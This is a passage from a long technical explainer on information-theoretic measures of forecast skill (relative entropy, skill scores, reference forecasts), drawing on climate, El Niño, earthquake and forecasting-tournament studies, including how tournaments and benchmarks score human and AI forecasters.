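Now average both sides over the outcomes and over all the forecasts that might be made. The left side becomes the average relative entropy of the forecast from today's climatology, which DelSole and Tippett call total climate predictability. The log₂(p/q) term becomes the mutual information between the observations and the outcome. This is initial-value predictability, the part that comes from knowing the current state of the weather or ocean. The forecasts average to q, so the remaining term becomes D(q||r). This is forced predictability, the part that comes from outside influences such as greenhouse gases:

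Total = initial-value + forced

Suppose a region's yearly average temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5°C around a trend of 0.03°C a year, and on average 60% of any departure from the trend carries over to the next year. The forecaster knows this year's temperature and the trend.

| Years ahead | Initial-value (bits) | Forced (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.322 | 0.003 | 0.325 |
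| 4 | 0.012 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 1.039 | 1.039 |

Information about the starting state fades with lead time, as it must in a Markov process, while the warming moves the climate further from today's. Total predictability is lowest about four years ahead and then rises, even though the observations become less and less informative.

#### Out-of-date references

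When the reference forecast comes from an earlier climate, the skill score includes predictability from forced climate change, though this is often left unstated. The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* says that the standard is often a 30-year average. In its example, the average of the past 30 years would be almost 0.5°C too cold for next year, nearly a full standard deviation. *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers* (2025) scores temperature forecasts for 2001–2021 against a climatology from 1981–2000. If temperatures had risen by half a standard deviation between the two periods, a forecaster who knew only about this rise would have a Brier skill of 0.15 for the event "warmer than the 1981–2000 median".

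Barnston (2010) found that seasonal forecasts were more skilful for temperature than for rainfall, partly because forecasters had correctly raised the probability of above-normal temperatures to reflect warming trends, though not by enough. The skill gained from this adjustment is real for a user who would otherwise plan from old averages, but it is little evidence of how well the forecasters understood any particular season.

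#### A climatology that is too broad

Climatology can also be too broad a prior. A climatology covering thousands of years would include ice ages, so a forecast that next month will not be in an ice age would count as informative. DelSole and Tippett propose using a conditional climatology instead, which is a forecast started from observations made some time ago. If it starts 30 years ago, changes that take much longer than that look the same in the forecast and the reference, so they no longer count towards predictability.

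Suppose the invented town is in a ten-year drought, with rain on 10% of days instead of 30%. If the prior is the long-run rate, a forecast of 0.1 has a relative entropy of 0.168 bits every day, although it only means that the drought is continuing. A forecast of 0.3 has a relative entropy of 0, although it would be welcome news. If the prior is instead a conditional climatology started a year ago, when the drought was already under way, the relative entropy is 0 for the 0.1 forecast and 0.222 bits for the 0.3 forecast.

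### Rivals, markets and crowds

The reference can also be another forecast. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a test for climate models, compares each new model with the median model from CMIP6, an international collection of climate models. It also reports results for climatology, as a minimum standard, and for a simple statistical model. Readers can then see whether a new model beats the median CMIP6 model and whether it beats climatology.

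Relative entropy needs particular care when the reference is a rival forecast. If one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.4, the relative entropy is 0.27 bits with the second forecast as the reference and 0.28 bits with the first. Each forecaster could claim to have improved on the other, and only a score based on outcomes can show who was closer to the truth.

A market price is a reference backed by money. In a talk on "weather roulette", Bröcker (2004) noted that the odds add the same amount to every gambler's growth rate, so they affect how much each gambler earns but not how the gamblers rank. The resident's wealth typically doubles every 3.6 days at odds set from climatology. It would take about 10 days to double at odds set from today's weather and would not grow at odds set from the barometer.

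Tournaments offer the crowd's forecast as a reference. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. On either score, a person who copies the crowd has zero skill relative to it, however accurate the crowd is, but may look very skilful relative to a flat 50% forecast. The crowd's forecast changes as news arrives, so a fair comparison uses the crowd's forecast from the same moment as the person's.

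### When a skill score rewards hedging

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. A skill score divides by a quantity that depends on the reference forecast's score. If that score varies with the outcome, errors count for more after some outcomes than after others, and the forecaster can gain by shifting probability towards the outcomes where errors count for more.

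The effect is severe if an analyst calculates a skill score for each day and averages them. In the invented town, climatology scores 0.49 on a rainy day and 0.09 on a dry one, so the same squared error lowers the skill score 5.4 times as much on a dry day. A resident who sees the barometer fall and honestly says 0.7 has an expected skill of −0.76. The resident does best by hiding what the barometer showed and saying 0.3, which guarantees a skill of 0. When the barometer is steady, the best forecast is 0.02 instead of 0.1.

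The usual formula divides one average score by another, which gives forecasters a much weaker incentive to misstate their probabilities. If the analyst takes the reference frequency from the same days, and a forecaster knows that each day has a 0.3 chance of rain, the forecast with the best expected skill score is about 0.28 over 30 days and 0.299 over 300. Taking the frequency, q, from separate data removes the incentive completely only if the analyst divides by the reference's long-run score, q(1 − q). Dividing by the reference's actual score leaves a small incentive.

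The ratio is also biased, especially with few forecasts. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) uses squared errors to calculate the skill of one system for predicting a quantity against another that is equally good. The expected skill should be 0, but it is −0.25 with 10 forecasts and −0.02 with 100. When the reference happens to do well, the denominator is small and the skill can be very negative, but when it happens to do badly, the skill still cannot exceed 1.

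Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between the two scores instead. The difference has no such bias, and it remains proper because the forecaster cannot change the reference's score. It is also easy to interpret in bits. The resident's gain of 0.275 bits over climatology means that the barometer forecasts typically gave the actual weather 21% more probability than climatology did.

But subtraction doesn't make a weak reference stronger. In the two-town example, the forecaster who only quotes local rates still gains 0.53 bits over the pooled rate and nothing over the local rates.

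## Why are some forecasts more informative, and do they prove more accurate?

Relative entropy varies from one forecast to the next even when the prior is fixed. If the distributions are normal, it can vary because the forecast mean lies further from climatology on some occasions than on others (the signal) or because the forecast spread changes (the dispersion). Forecasters would like to know in advance which forecasts to rely on. They usually judge this by the spread of the ensemble, since runs that agree seem to deserve more trust, but spread has often been a weak guide to skill. Several researchers have used models to find out why.

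In each experiment, the researchers draw many starting states from a model's long-run behaviour and run the model many times from slightly different versions of each. They then calculate the relative entropy of each ensemble from the model's climatology. The forecasts are right by construction, because the model stands in for nature.

### Signal or spread?

Kleeman began in 2002 with a damped oscillator driven by random shocks, a simple model of the swing between El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. In a linear model like this, all forecasts with the same lead time have the same spread, so only the signal can vary.

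The information in a forecast can vary greatly with the starting conditions. Suppose that sea temperature and the store of warm water below the surface follow each other in a four-year cycle, and that departures from normal shrink by half each year. If the store is two standard deviations above normal today and the temperature is normal, the forecast mean for next year's temperature is one standard deviation above normal, and the relative entropy for the two quantities together is 0.78 bits. If both are normal today, it is 0.05 bits. The forecast spread is 87% of the climatological spread in both cases, so spread alone would not distinguish the two forecasts. The example also shows that a signal can pass from one variable to another instead of persisting in the same one, as Kleeman points out.

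Kleeman's 2002 study also covered a fuller El Niño model and Lorenz's 1963 model of chaos. Kleeman, Majda and Timofeyev used the truncated Burgers model, a simplified fluid equation, in *Quantifying predictability in a model with statistical features of the atmosphere* (2002). Kleeman used a model of the global atmosphere in *Limits, Variability, and General Behavior of Statistical Predictability of the Midlatitude Atmosphere* (2008).

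| Model | Starting states | Runs from each | What mainly varied between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Niño model, six months ahead | 100 | 100 | Signal |
| Lorenz's 1963 model | 1,000 | 100,000 | Spread, at least at short range |
| Truncated Burgers model | 100 | 500 | Both at short range, signal somewhat more later |
| Global atmosphere model | 48 | 1,000 | Signal |

Lorenz's model is the exception. Its state circles one of two centres and occasionally switches to the other. Runs that start near a switch soon separate, while others stay together for a while, and the spread therefore differs greatly between forecasts. The forecast distribution often has two peaks, so the formulas for normal distributions worked poorly. Meteorologists have often used this model as a simple analogue of weather, which may have encouraged them to concentrate on spread.

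The Burgers model has 100 variables instead of three, and its large-scale patterns last much longer than its small-scale ones, as in the atmosphere. For the ten variables that describe the largest patterns, the signal accounted for almost all the variation in relative entropy at every lead time. For all 100 variables together, signal and spread mattered about equally in short forecasts. Kleeman and colleagues attribute this to a peculiarity of the model. It conserves energy, so all the starting states have nearly the same total signal, and only the spread varies.

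They also distinguish the size of each part from how much it varies. Each variable's starting uncertainty had a standard deviation one hundredth of the climatological one, which gives an initial dispersion of 5.9 bits per variable, compared with an average signal of 0.7 bits. But this initial dispersion depends on how precisely the researchers assume they know the starting state. It is the same for every forecast, so it cannot explain why one forecast is more informative than another.

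In the global atmosphere model, the signal was the better guide to relative entropy at all lead times, especially short ones. Kleeman suggests that this may explain why ensemble spread is a disappointing guide to the skill of weather forecasts. Forecasts with a large signal in the first days tended to have one later, and forecasts from a few starting states still had an unusually large signal after two weeks.

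However, the experiment gave every starting state the same uncertainty. Real weather centres know some states of the atmosphere better than others, which would make spread vary more, so dispersion may matter more in real short-range forecasts than in the experiment. Even in the model, the correlation between dispersion and relative entropy rose from 0 to 0.45 within a day. After five to ten days, when unstable weather had had time to affect the spread, the signal still mattered more than dispersion.

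How long a forecast stays informative also depends on the region and season. In a separate experiment with 9,600 runs from one starting state, the global forecast became almost indistinguishable from climatology after about 45 days. This is longer than Lorenz's two weeks because it is based on any detectable difference in the distribution of large-scale patterns, not on detailed weather. The forecast lost its information sooner in the northern storm tracks, where it was winter, than in the southern one, where it was summer and some information remained after 90 days. Kleeman suspects the cause is the change of wind with height, which is about five times stronger in winter. Doubling the model's horizontal resolution hardly changed the global limit, but the model left out detailed convection, which drives much tropical weather.

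#### Seasonal rainfall and the Pacific

Relative entropy also followed the signal in a study of seasonal rainfall. For *Measuring the potential utility of seasonal climate predictions* (2004), Tippett, Kleeman and Tang ran an atmosphere model 24 times for each year from 1950, using the observed sea temperatures. They examined December to February in South Florida and Cuba, March to May in northeast Brazil, and October to December in Kenya. Relative entropy had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with the squared shift in the mean, but only −0.35 to 0.01 with the ensemble variance.

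These figures could be high simply because the squared shift is part of relative entropy. Tippett and colleagues therefore replaced each year's ensemble with one that had the same mean and a standard spread and shape. The replacement differed detectably from the original in only a few years, but 24 runs are enough to detect only fairly large changes in spread.

Spread matters more in the eastern Pacific. Fang and Chen (2022), in *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity*, used a six-variable model with 2,000 runs per forecast to study El Niño events, some warmest in the central Pacific and others near South America. The signal dominated forecasts of central Pacific temperature, but signal and dispersion both contributed strongly in the east. Sudden bursts of westerly wind, which nobody can predict many months ahead, set off many eastern events. When Fang and Chen removed these bursts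 from the model, its eastern forecasts became much too narrow.

Kleeman suggests that signal matters most when a system has slow and fast parts that change at very different speeds, such as the ocean and the weather above it. A large departure from normal in the slow part takes a long time to disappear, while the fast part adds about the same uncertainty to every forecast. This explanation fits most of the experiments, but Kleeman says it needs further study. In the eastern Pacific, for example, random disturbances do not always add the same spread.

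### Why an informative forecast can have larger errors

In the invented town, the forecast after a falling barometer has higher relative entropy than the forecast after a steady one, but it is also more uncertain. Its expected Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.09 after a steady barometer, although both forecasts give the correct probabilities.

Quantities such as temperature behave similarly. Suppose an index of Pacific temperature has a climatological mean of 0, and two correct forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.5, one with a mean of +2 and the other with a mean of 0. Both forecasts have a root-mean-square error of 0.5, because that error depends only on the spread. Using the climatological mean instead would give an error of 2.06 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A larger signal therefore means that climatology would have done worse, but it does not imply a smaller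 forecast error.

Relative entropy will be only weakly related to the size of forecast errors when the signal dominates. The fair test is whether forecasts with high relative entropy improve more on the prior.

### Claimed and actual information

Let t be the true distribution of outcomes given the evidence, which may differ from the forecast p. A forecaster's gain over the prior q on the logarithmic score is log₂(p/q) for the outcome that occurs. Outcomes occur with probabilities t, so the expected gain is the sum of t log₂(p/q). Writing log₂(p/q) as log₂(t/q) − log₂(t/p) and averaging each part gives

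Expected gain = D(t||q) − D(t||p)

D(t||q) is the information that a forecaster could have given with the true probabilities, and D(t||p) is the penalty for getting them wrong. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) similarly separates the loss that no method can avoid from the loss that comes from the method. If the forecast is right, p equals t, the penalty is zero and the expected gain is D(p||q). The relative entropy D(p||q) is therefore the gain that a forecaster claims, and it is the true expected gain only if the forecast probabilities are right.

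The table compares claimed and actual gains for two rain forecasters, the overconfident neighbour, who says 0.9 when rain follows 70% of the time, and a more timid one. It also includes two forecasts at Kleeman's location, where climatology has a mean of 14°C and a standard deviation of 4°C.

| Forecast | Truth | Claimed gain (bits) | Actual expected gain (bits) | Gain from a correct forecast (bits) |
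|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Rain 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 14°C, standard deviation 0.5°C | 14°C, standard deviation 1°C | 2.29 | 0.16 | 1.32 |
| 8°C, standard deviation 4°C | 11°C, standard deviation 4°C | 1.62 | 0 | 0.41 |

The timid forecaster claims less than half of the forecast's actual value, while the other three overstate their gain. The 14°C forecast loses almost all its value when the forecaster halves the true spread, even with the right centre. The 8°C forecast loses all its value when the forecaster doubles the true shift, even in the right direction.

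An exaggerated forecast can also be worse than none. A forecast of 0.9 does worse than climatology on the logarithmic score whenever the true chance of rain, t, is below 0.64, even if that chance is well above the prior of 0.3. We cannot detect this from p and q alone, because neither includes t.

#### Imperfect models

Perfect-model experiments avoid the problem by making p equal to t. Smith (2006), in *Predictability past predictability present*, objects that this "perfect model scenario" is not the real world, where all models are "useful but imperfect". Users of an ensemble will overestimate how much they know if it is too narrow or if it leaves out a source of randomness, as Fang and Chen's model without wind bursts does.

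A model with the wrong climate also gives misleading figures. Suppose a model of the invented town produces rain on 40% of days in the long run instead of 30%. Its forecast for a day ten years ahead is 0.4, so its relative entropy from the town's climatology is 0.033 bits and will never reach zero. The forecast therefore appears to have predictability at any range, although its actual expected gain is −0.031 bits. Fang and Chen therefore require a model to reproduce the observed climatology and to lose its memory of the starting state as quickly as nature does.

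Researchers can partly meet the climatology requirement by comparing each forecast with the model's own climatology, as Tippett and colleagues did. This removes the constant 0.033 bits, but it doesn't correct a model in which the influence of the initial conditions fades too slowly or too quickly.

#### DelSole's bounds

*Predictability and Information Theory. Part II* (DelSole, 2005) measures the information in imperfect forecasts using the distribution of real outcomes that follow each forecast, instead of the forecast distribution. If the neighbour says 0.9 and rain follows 70% of the time, the calculation uses 0.7. The average information measured this way is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, which forecasters cannot increase by exaggerating or otherwise changing the numbers. The neighbour's forecasts of 0.9 and 0 imply an average of 0.725 bits, but the barometer provides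 only 0.275.

The mutual information between a model run and the real weather cannot exceed the average predictability of either the real system or the forecast system, because the run and the weather are connected only through the observations used to start the run. The run cannot contain more information about the weather than those observations do, or more than it retains about the observations.

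The second bound, set by the model's own predictability, applies to a single run and not to a recalibrated ensemble. Suppose a model's runs produce rain 40% of the time after a falling barometer and 25% after a steady one. It rains in 30% of all runs, which matches the real climate, but the model's average relative entropy is only 0.017 bits. A single run shows only rain or no rain, so it can supply at most 0.017 bits about the real weather. But a resident with a large ensemble can see whether the share of rainy runs is 40% or 25%. Once the resident has learned from past outcomes that the real chances of rain in these cases are 70% and 10%, the ensemble provides all 0.275 bits.

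### Evidence from real seasons

Tippett and colleagues compared their simulations with observed rainfall up to 1998. They correlated the average of the 24 runs with a single model run, which gives the skill to expect if nature behaves like the model, and then with the observed rainfall. For normal distributions, a correlation of r converts to −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of mutual information.

| Region | Correlation with a model run | Correlation with real rainfall | Information if the model were perfect (bits) | Information about real rainfall (bits) |
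|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Florida and Cuba | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Northeast Brazil | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Kenya | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

The model's estimate of its own accuracy is nearly right for Florida, too high for Brazil and much too low for Kenya. With 49 years of observations, chance could just about explain why accuracy was lower than estimated in Brazil, but hardly why it was higher in Kenya. Kenya's observed rainfall followed the average of the runs more closely than the individual runs did, much as in the example of the timid model. Kenyan rainfall probably varies more at random in the model than in reality.

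These correlations summarise all the years together. A correlation is a sum of yearly terms, each proportional to the forecast anomaly times the observed anomaly, so Tippett and colleagues could check whether the forecasts were more successful in years with high relative entropy. The yearly terms had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.94 with relative entropy.

Some of that agreement follows from the arithmetic, because the product can be large only when the forecast anomaly is large. But if the simulations had no skill, the large products would be negative as often as positive. So when the model predicted a big departure from normal, the rainfall usually departed in the same direction, though not always. Florida in 1992 and Kenya in 1961 were among the five years with the highest relative entropy in their regions, and both had large errors. In many of the years with the lowest relative entropy,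 the rainfall was within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean, but climatology would have done about as well.

The simulations used sea temperatures that a real forecaster would not yet know, so they test only how well the model predicted rain from sea temperatures.

#### Forecasts of El Niño

Tang, Kleeman and Moore (2008), in *Comparison of Information-based Measures of Forecast Uncertainty in Ensemble ENSO Prediction*, compared relative entropy with the skill of two El Niño models for 1981–1998. They found a "triangular relationship", in which forecasts with large relative entropy were likely to be reliable, but the skill of those with small relative entropy varied widely.

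The theory predicts a triangular relationship between relative entropy and accuracy. If the forecast mean is two climatological standard deviations above normal and the forecast standard deviation is a quarter of the climatological one, a warm outcome is almost certain, and the forecast will look good. If the mean is only 0.2 climatological standard deviations above normal and the spread is close to that of climatology, the chance of a warm outcome is 58%, so whether the forecast appears to succeed is mostly luck. A forecast with low relative entropy adds little to climatology, but it won't necessarily fail.

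Tang, Kleeman and Moore (2004), in *A simple method for estimating variations in the predictability of ENSO*, suggest that the skill of El Niño models may come mainly from a few successful predictions that start from a large signal. If so, a model's average skill over many years would overstate the skill users can expect in an ordinary year.

Eighteen years contain only a few El Niño cycles, so *Relationship between predictability and forecast skill of ENSO on various time scales* (Cheng, Tang and Chen, 2011) extended the comparison to 148 years. It used forecasts started in every month from 1856 to 2003, each with 100 runs covering the next 24 months. The triangle appeared again. Relative entropy had a correlation of 0.55 with the skill of individual forecasts, measured by how closely the forecast and outcome moved together over the 24 months. It was only weakly related to the mean squared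 error, which was more strongly correlated with the entropy difference (−0.33).

The 0.55 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cheng and colleagues compared the individual forecasts with one of the model's own runs, picked at random, instead of with observations. It shows how relative entropy would relate to skill if the model were perfect. The signal was much larger than the dispersion in the late nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, when El Niño was strong, but the two were similar in size between about 1910 and 1940, when El Niño was weak.

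Cheng and colleagues used observations to test the forecasts' average information. For lead times of 4 to 24 months, the average relative entropy was close to the value implied by the forecasts' correlation with real sea temperatures. For the first three months it was too high. They suggest that the runs had not yet had time to separate, so the ensemble was too narrow. When they repeated the test with a model run in place of the observations, the discrepancy disappeared. After the first few months, the forecasts therefore contained about the right amount of information on average over the 148 years, although individual forecasts could still be wrong.

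#### The Asian monsoon

In *Information-based potential predictability of the Asian summer monsoon in a coupled model*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2012) compared observations with individual forecasts by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction for the 28 summers from 1981 to 2008, with 15 runs each. A forecast's relative entropy was closely related to how much it contributed to the overall correlation with observations, but poorly related to its absolute error.

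This is the pattern to expect when the signal dominates, and it supports using relative entropy to pick out the seasons in which a forecast is most likely to improve on climatology. The spread is a better guide to the likely size of the error. Most of the monsoon's predictability came from El Niño, so these results are not fully independent of those for El Niño itself.

#### Different kinds of El Niño

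Fang and Chen calculated the information for individual events and found variation that an average would hide. Forecasts started in an El Niño year generally stayed informative for 6 to 10 months, but those started in a La Niña year often did so for more than two years. For some starting dates, information about the central Pacific almost vanished and then returned, mainly because El Niño tends to turn into La Niña.

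The El Niño of 2015 shows how much a forecast's information can depend on its starting date. Forecasts that started in April or June were highly informative, while those from March, May and July contained almost nothing beyond climatology. The difference came from bursts of westerly wind, which suddenly stopped in May. In this case the informative forecasts were also more accurate, and the average of the runs predicted the event much better from April or June than from May.

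For four of six central Pacific events, the forecasts clearly differed from climatology about 20 months ahead. The forecasts for 2002–03 and 2009–10 were skilful. For 1994–95, the average of the runs was far from what happened, and only some individual runs came close. Fang and Chen conclude that a large information gain doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The poor average for 1994–95 doesn't show that the forecast distribution was wrong, since it gave the observed event some probability, but there are too few events to confirm that the distribution was right.

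They also tested the perfect-model assumption directly. They divided a 2,000-year simulation into 54 segments, each as long as the observed record from 1982 to 2019, and compared the model's forecast errors for the real Pacific with its errors for the simulated segments. The real errors were within the normal range of the simulated ones. This supports the assumption more strongly than most perfect-model studies do, but the test checked only the average of the runs, not their spread.

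The model's predictability also had no "spring barrier", the sharp loss of skill that many real forecasting systems show when predicting El Niño through the northern spring. Fang and Chen infer that forecasters with better information in spring might be able to predict El Niño much further ahead. But their model may instead retain information through the spring that the real Pacific loses, in which case the extra predictability exists only in the model. More accurate spring forecasts would be the best evidence that this predictability is real.

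## How are the measures used in practice?

Forecasters in different fields collect outcomes at different speeds. A weather station records one every day, a seismologist may wait years for enough earthquakes to compare two models, and a forecast of one election has only one outcome. This affects which scores people use, what they compare those scores with, and how much they can conclude.

### Weather

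More than twenty years ago, Roulston and Smith tested forecasts of whether the temperature at Heathrow would be above its seasonal average. If Q of the 51 runs in the European Centre's ensemble were above average, they set the probability of a warm day to (Q + ½)/52, counting an imaginary 52nd run as half warm and half cold. With 30 warm runs the probability is 0.587, which scores 0.77 bits if the day is warm and 1.27 if it is cold. With 51 warm runs, the score is 0.014 bits on a warm day and 6.7 on a cold one. Without the imaginary run, the average score would have been infinite if all 51 runs were wrong on even one day.

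The average score of about 0.63 bits up to three days ahead is what a reliable forecaster would get by being 84% sure every day. Roulston and Smith counted the runs without correcting the ensemble's errors. An ensemble that is too narrow can score as badly as climatology and still contain some information, so recalibrated forecasts might have stayed below 1 bit, the score without any forecast, for a little longer than nine days.

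Recent tests of machine-learned ensembles such as GenCast rely mostly on the continuous ranked probability score and on Brier skill scores for extremes. In the AI Weather Quest, ECMWF's contest for AI forecasts, the choice of score depends on whether the categories have an order, according to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*.

Temperature categories such as cold, normal and warm have an order, so the contest uses a ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives the three categories probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, another gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and it turns out warm. On Brier's original scale both score 0.38. On the ranked score the first gets 0.29 and the second 0.34, because the second put more probability on cold, the category furthest from what happened. The Madden–Julian Oscillation has phases that follow one another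 in a cycle, and it can also be inactive, so its categories have no natural lowest or highest. For these forecasts the contest uses the Brier skill score, with climatology as the reference.

#### A contest scored in bits

Lawson's proposed student contest would use information gain instead. The baseline forecast would come from the percentiles of a large combined ensemble, and a player's score would be the logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the outcome to the baseline's. A player who copied the baseline would get 0 bits. Lawson would also split each player's total into reliability and discrimination, which corresponds to resolution in the Brier score. Players could then see whether they were losing bits through bad calibration or because they could not tell one day from another.

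Lawson argues that meteorologists increasingly need to learn information theory because language models and neural networks often learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is equivalent to the logarithmic score. *Decoding the Atmosphere* adds that Brier scores for different variables are hard to compare, since a difference of 0.01 can mean very different things for rain and for wind.

The main weakness of the plan, which Lawson acknowledges, is that organisers must choose subjectively how close a probability can get to 0 or 1. If the baseline gives rain a 0.3 chance and a player is as sure of rain as the rules allow, a limit of 0.99 lets the player gain 1.72 bits or lose 6.1. Raising the limit to 0.999 increases the possible gain only to 1.74 bits, but the possible loss to 9.5.

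### Earthquakes

Seismologists usually forecast a rate, the expected number of earthquakes in each small area and range of magnitudes over some period. They compare a model with a reference by its information gain per earthquake, which is the difference in logarithmic score divided by the number of earthquakes that occurred. If both models treat earthquakes as independent events, the gain in nats is

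Gain = (1/N) × Σ ln(λ_A/λ_B) − (N_A − N_B)/N

Here N is the number of earthquakes that occurred, and the sum runs over them. The model and the reference forecast rates λ_A and λ_B for the place and magnitude of each earthquake, and N_A and N_B earthquakes in total. The last term stops a modeller from improving the score simply by raising every rate.

Suppose a region consists of a fault zone and a quiet zone. The reference forecast is five earthquakes in each zone over the next five years, while the model's forecast is eight in the fault zone and two in the quiet zone. If the earthquakes match the model's forecast, its information gain per earthquake is [8 ln(8/5) + 2 ln(2/5)]/10 = 0.193 nats, or 0.278 bits. This is the relative entropy of the model's distribution across the two zones (0.8 and 0.2) from the reference's (0.5 and 0.5). Doubling both of the model's rates would add ln 2 nats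 per earthquake but subtract 1 nat because the model would then forecast ten more earthquakes than the reference. The model would score 0.11 nats per earthquake worse than the reference.

If one of the ten earthquakes strikes the quiet zone instead of the fault zone, the gain drops from 0.278 bits to 0.078. Even if the model is exactly right, its expected gain reaches twice the standard error (the typical error in an average caused by chance) only after about 33 earthquakes.

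Real experiments have samples of about that size. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international programme, tests models only on earthquakes that occur after the modellers have submitted their forecasts. It grew out of an experiment in California, in which 17 forecasts competed from 2006 to 2010. California had 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in that time. The best forecast, one of the simpler ones, came from smoothing a map of where earthquakes as small as magnitude 2 had struck since 1981. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the map contained much more evidence than a map of only large earthquakes would have.

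The programme has also considered a gambling-style score, in which models share out the stakes on each area. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* proves that this score is in general improper, so the model closest to the truth may not have the best score on average.

### How many outcomes a verdict needs

The town's record shows how the number of outcomes needed depends on the forecasts being compared. The resident's advantage on each day is the Brier score of someone who always says 0.3 minus the resident's score. When rain follows a falling barometer, the resident scores 0.09 and the other person 0.49, so the advantage is 0.40. When a dry day follows instead, the advantage is −0.40. Over all 300 days it averages 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

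After n independent days, the standard error of the average is 0.24/√n, so it takes about 36 days for the resident's advantage over climatology to equal two standard errors.

| Rival forecaster | Resident's average advantage | Standard deviation | Independent days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident without barometer | 0.080 | 0.240 | 36 |
| Overconfident neighbour | 0.020 | 0.117 | about 140 |
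| Resident who forgets the prior | 0.014 | 0.093 | about 160 |

A smaller advantage takes longer to detect, so the resident needs about four times as many days to be distinguished from someone who also reads the barometer. Detection is no quicker with the logarithmic score, which takes 35 days for the comparison with climatology and 156 days for the comparison with the resident who forgets the prior.

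These figures also understate the number of days needed. After 36 days, the resident's lead will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the lead as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of a clear result, an analyst needs about twice as many days.

#### Different questions

The calculation assumes that both forecasters forecast the same days. If they forecast different days, each one's average also depends on how hard their days were. The resident and the person who always says 0.3 would then need about 54 days each instead of 36 shared ones. The resident and the person who forgets the prior would need about 2,100 days each instead of 160 shared ones. Shared questions matter most when the forecasters are close in skill, as the leading people and AI systems now are.

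#### Correlated questions

Correlated outcomes also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the correlation between daily advantages within each five-day spell of weather is 0.5, the effective number of days is a third of the actual number, so the number of days required rises from 36 to 108.

The problem is worse in forecasting tournaments, which often ask many questions about one event. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. Many answers would be yes if the strain spread, and nearly all would be no if it did not. Metaculus proposed weighting each question in a group of N logically related questions by log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). A group of three then counts as 1.5 questions and a group of 64 as about six.

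The weights changed the rankings considerably. One bot, which had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms that counted as only 1.5 after weighting, rose from 13th to 6th. Another, which had forecast on more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus admits that the degree of correlation is often a matter of judgment. The large changes in rank suggest that a leaderboard based on 100 questions depends a lot on luck, however the organisers weight the questions.

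### Questions about world events

From 2011 to 2015 the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a forecasting tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, like whether a country would hold an election by June or whether inflation would rise. The organisers used Brier's original score, which ranges from 0 to 2. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of volunteers, the most accurate of whom became known as superforecasters.

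#### Good Judgment Open

The project's public website reports three figures, according to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*: a Brier score, a median score and a relative Brier score, which is its main measure. The site calculates a Brier score for each day a person has a forecast in place, then averages the daily scores. The median score is the median of everyone's Brier scores on the same question, so it shows how difficult the question proved to be. A score of 0.10 is good if the median was 0.25 but poor if it was 0.02.

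Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that the site's scoring rule is not proper. Any average over days is a problem when a question can close early. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within ten days, and the chance is 10% each day. The honest opening forecast is 0.65. If the minister resigns on the first day, the opening forecast determines the whole score, but if the minister stays all ten days, it determines only a tenth. The opening forecast with the best expected score is 0.87, because the opening forecast tends to count for more when the answer is yes.

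Prizes can distort forecasts even when the score is proper. Sempere and Lawsen note that Metaculus tournaments pay the top few entrants, which encourages people to misstate their probabilities. An entrant whose honest forecasts match the crowd's will finish near the middle. Exaggerating those forecasts gives the entrant a small chance of coming first, and finishing last is no worse than finishing in the middle.

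#### Metaculus

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score but subtracts a reference, partly because people found it confusing that the plain logarithmic score was always negative. Its Baseline score uses a flat prior as the reference. In the invented town, the resident would score 0.394 bits a day, including the 0.119 bits that anyone could get from the town record. The Peer score uses the other forecasters on the same question as the reference. Peer scores sum to zero across all the forecasters, so a positive score means better than average.

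The Peer score compares forecasters on the same outcome, so it adjusts for difficulty without a model of what makes a question hard. But it depends on who else takes part. Metaculus's combined community forecast has an average Peer score of 14.8, which means it typically gives the actual outcome about 16% more probability than its competitors do. A bot that scores 14.8 in a tournament against other bots has outperformed different competitors, and Metaculus warns against treating the two scores as equivalent.

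Metaculus compares bots with people using a head-to-head score, 100 × ln(p_bots/p_pros), where each p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A score of −10 means that the bots typically gave that outcome about 10% less probability than the professionals did. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions, and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. They choose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't help a bot get selected.

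#### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI systems, began with a plain Brier score, which was enough because every forecaster had answered the same questions. But its superforecasters answered only one set, in July 2024, and new AI systems answer new sets every two weeks. The benchmark now uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score instead, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

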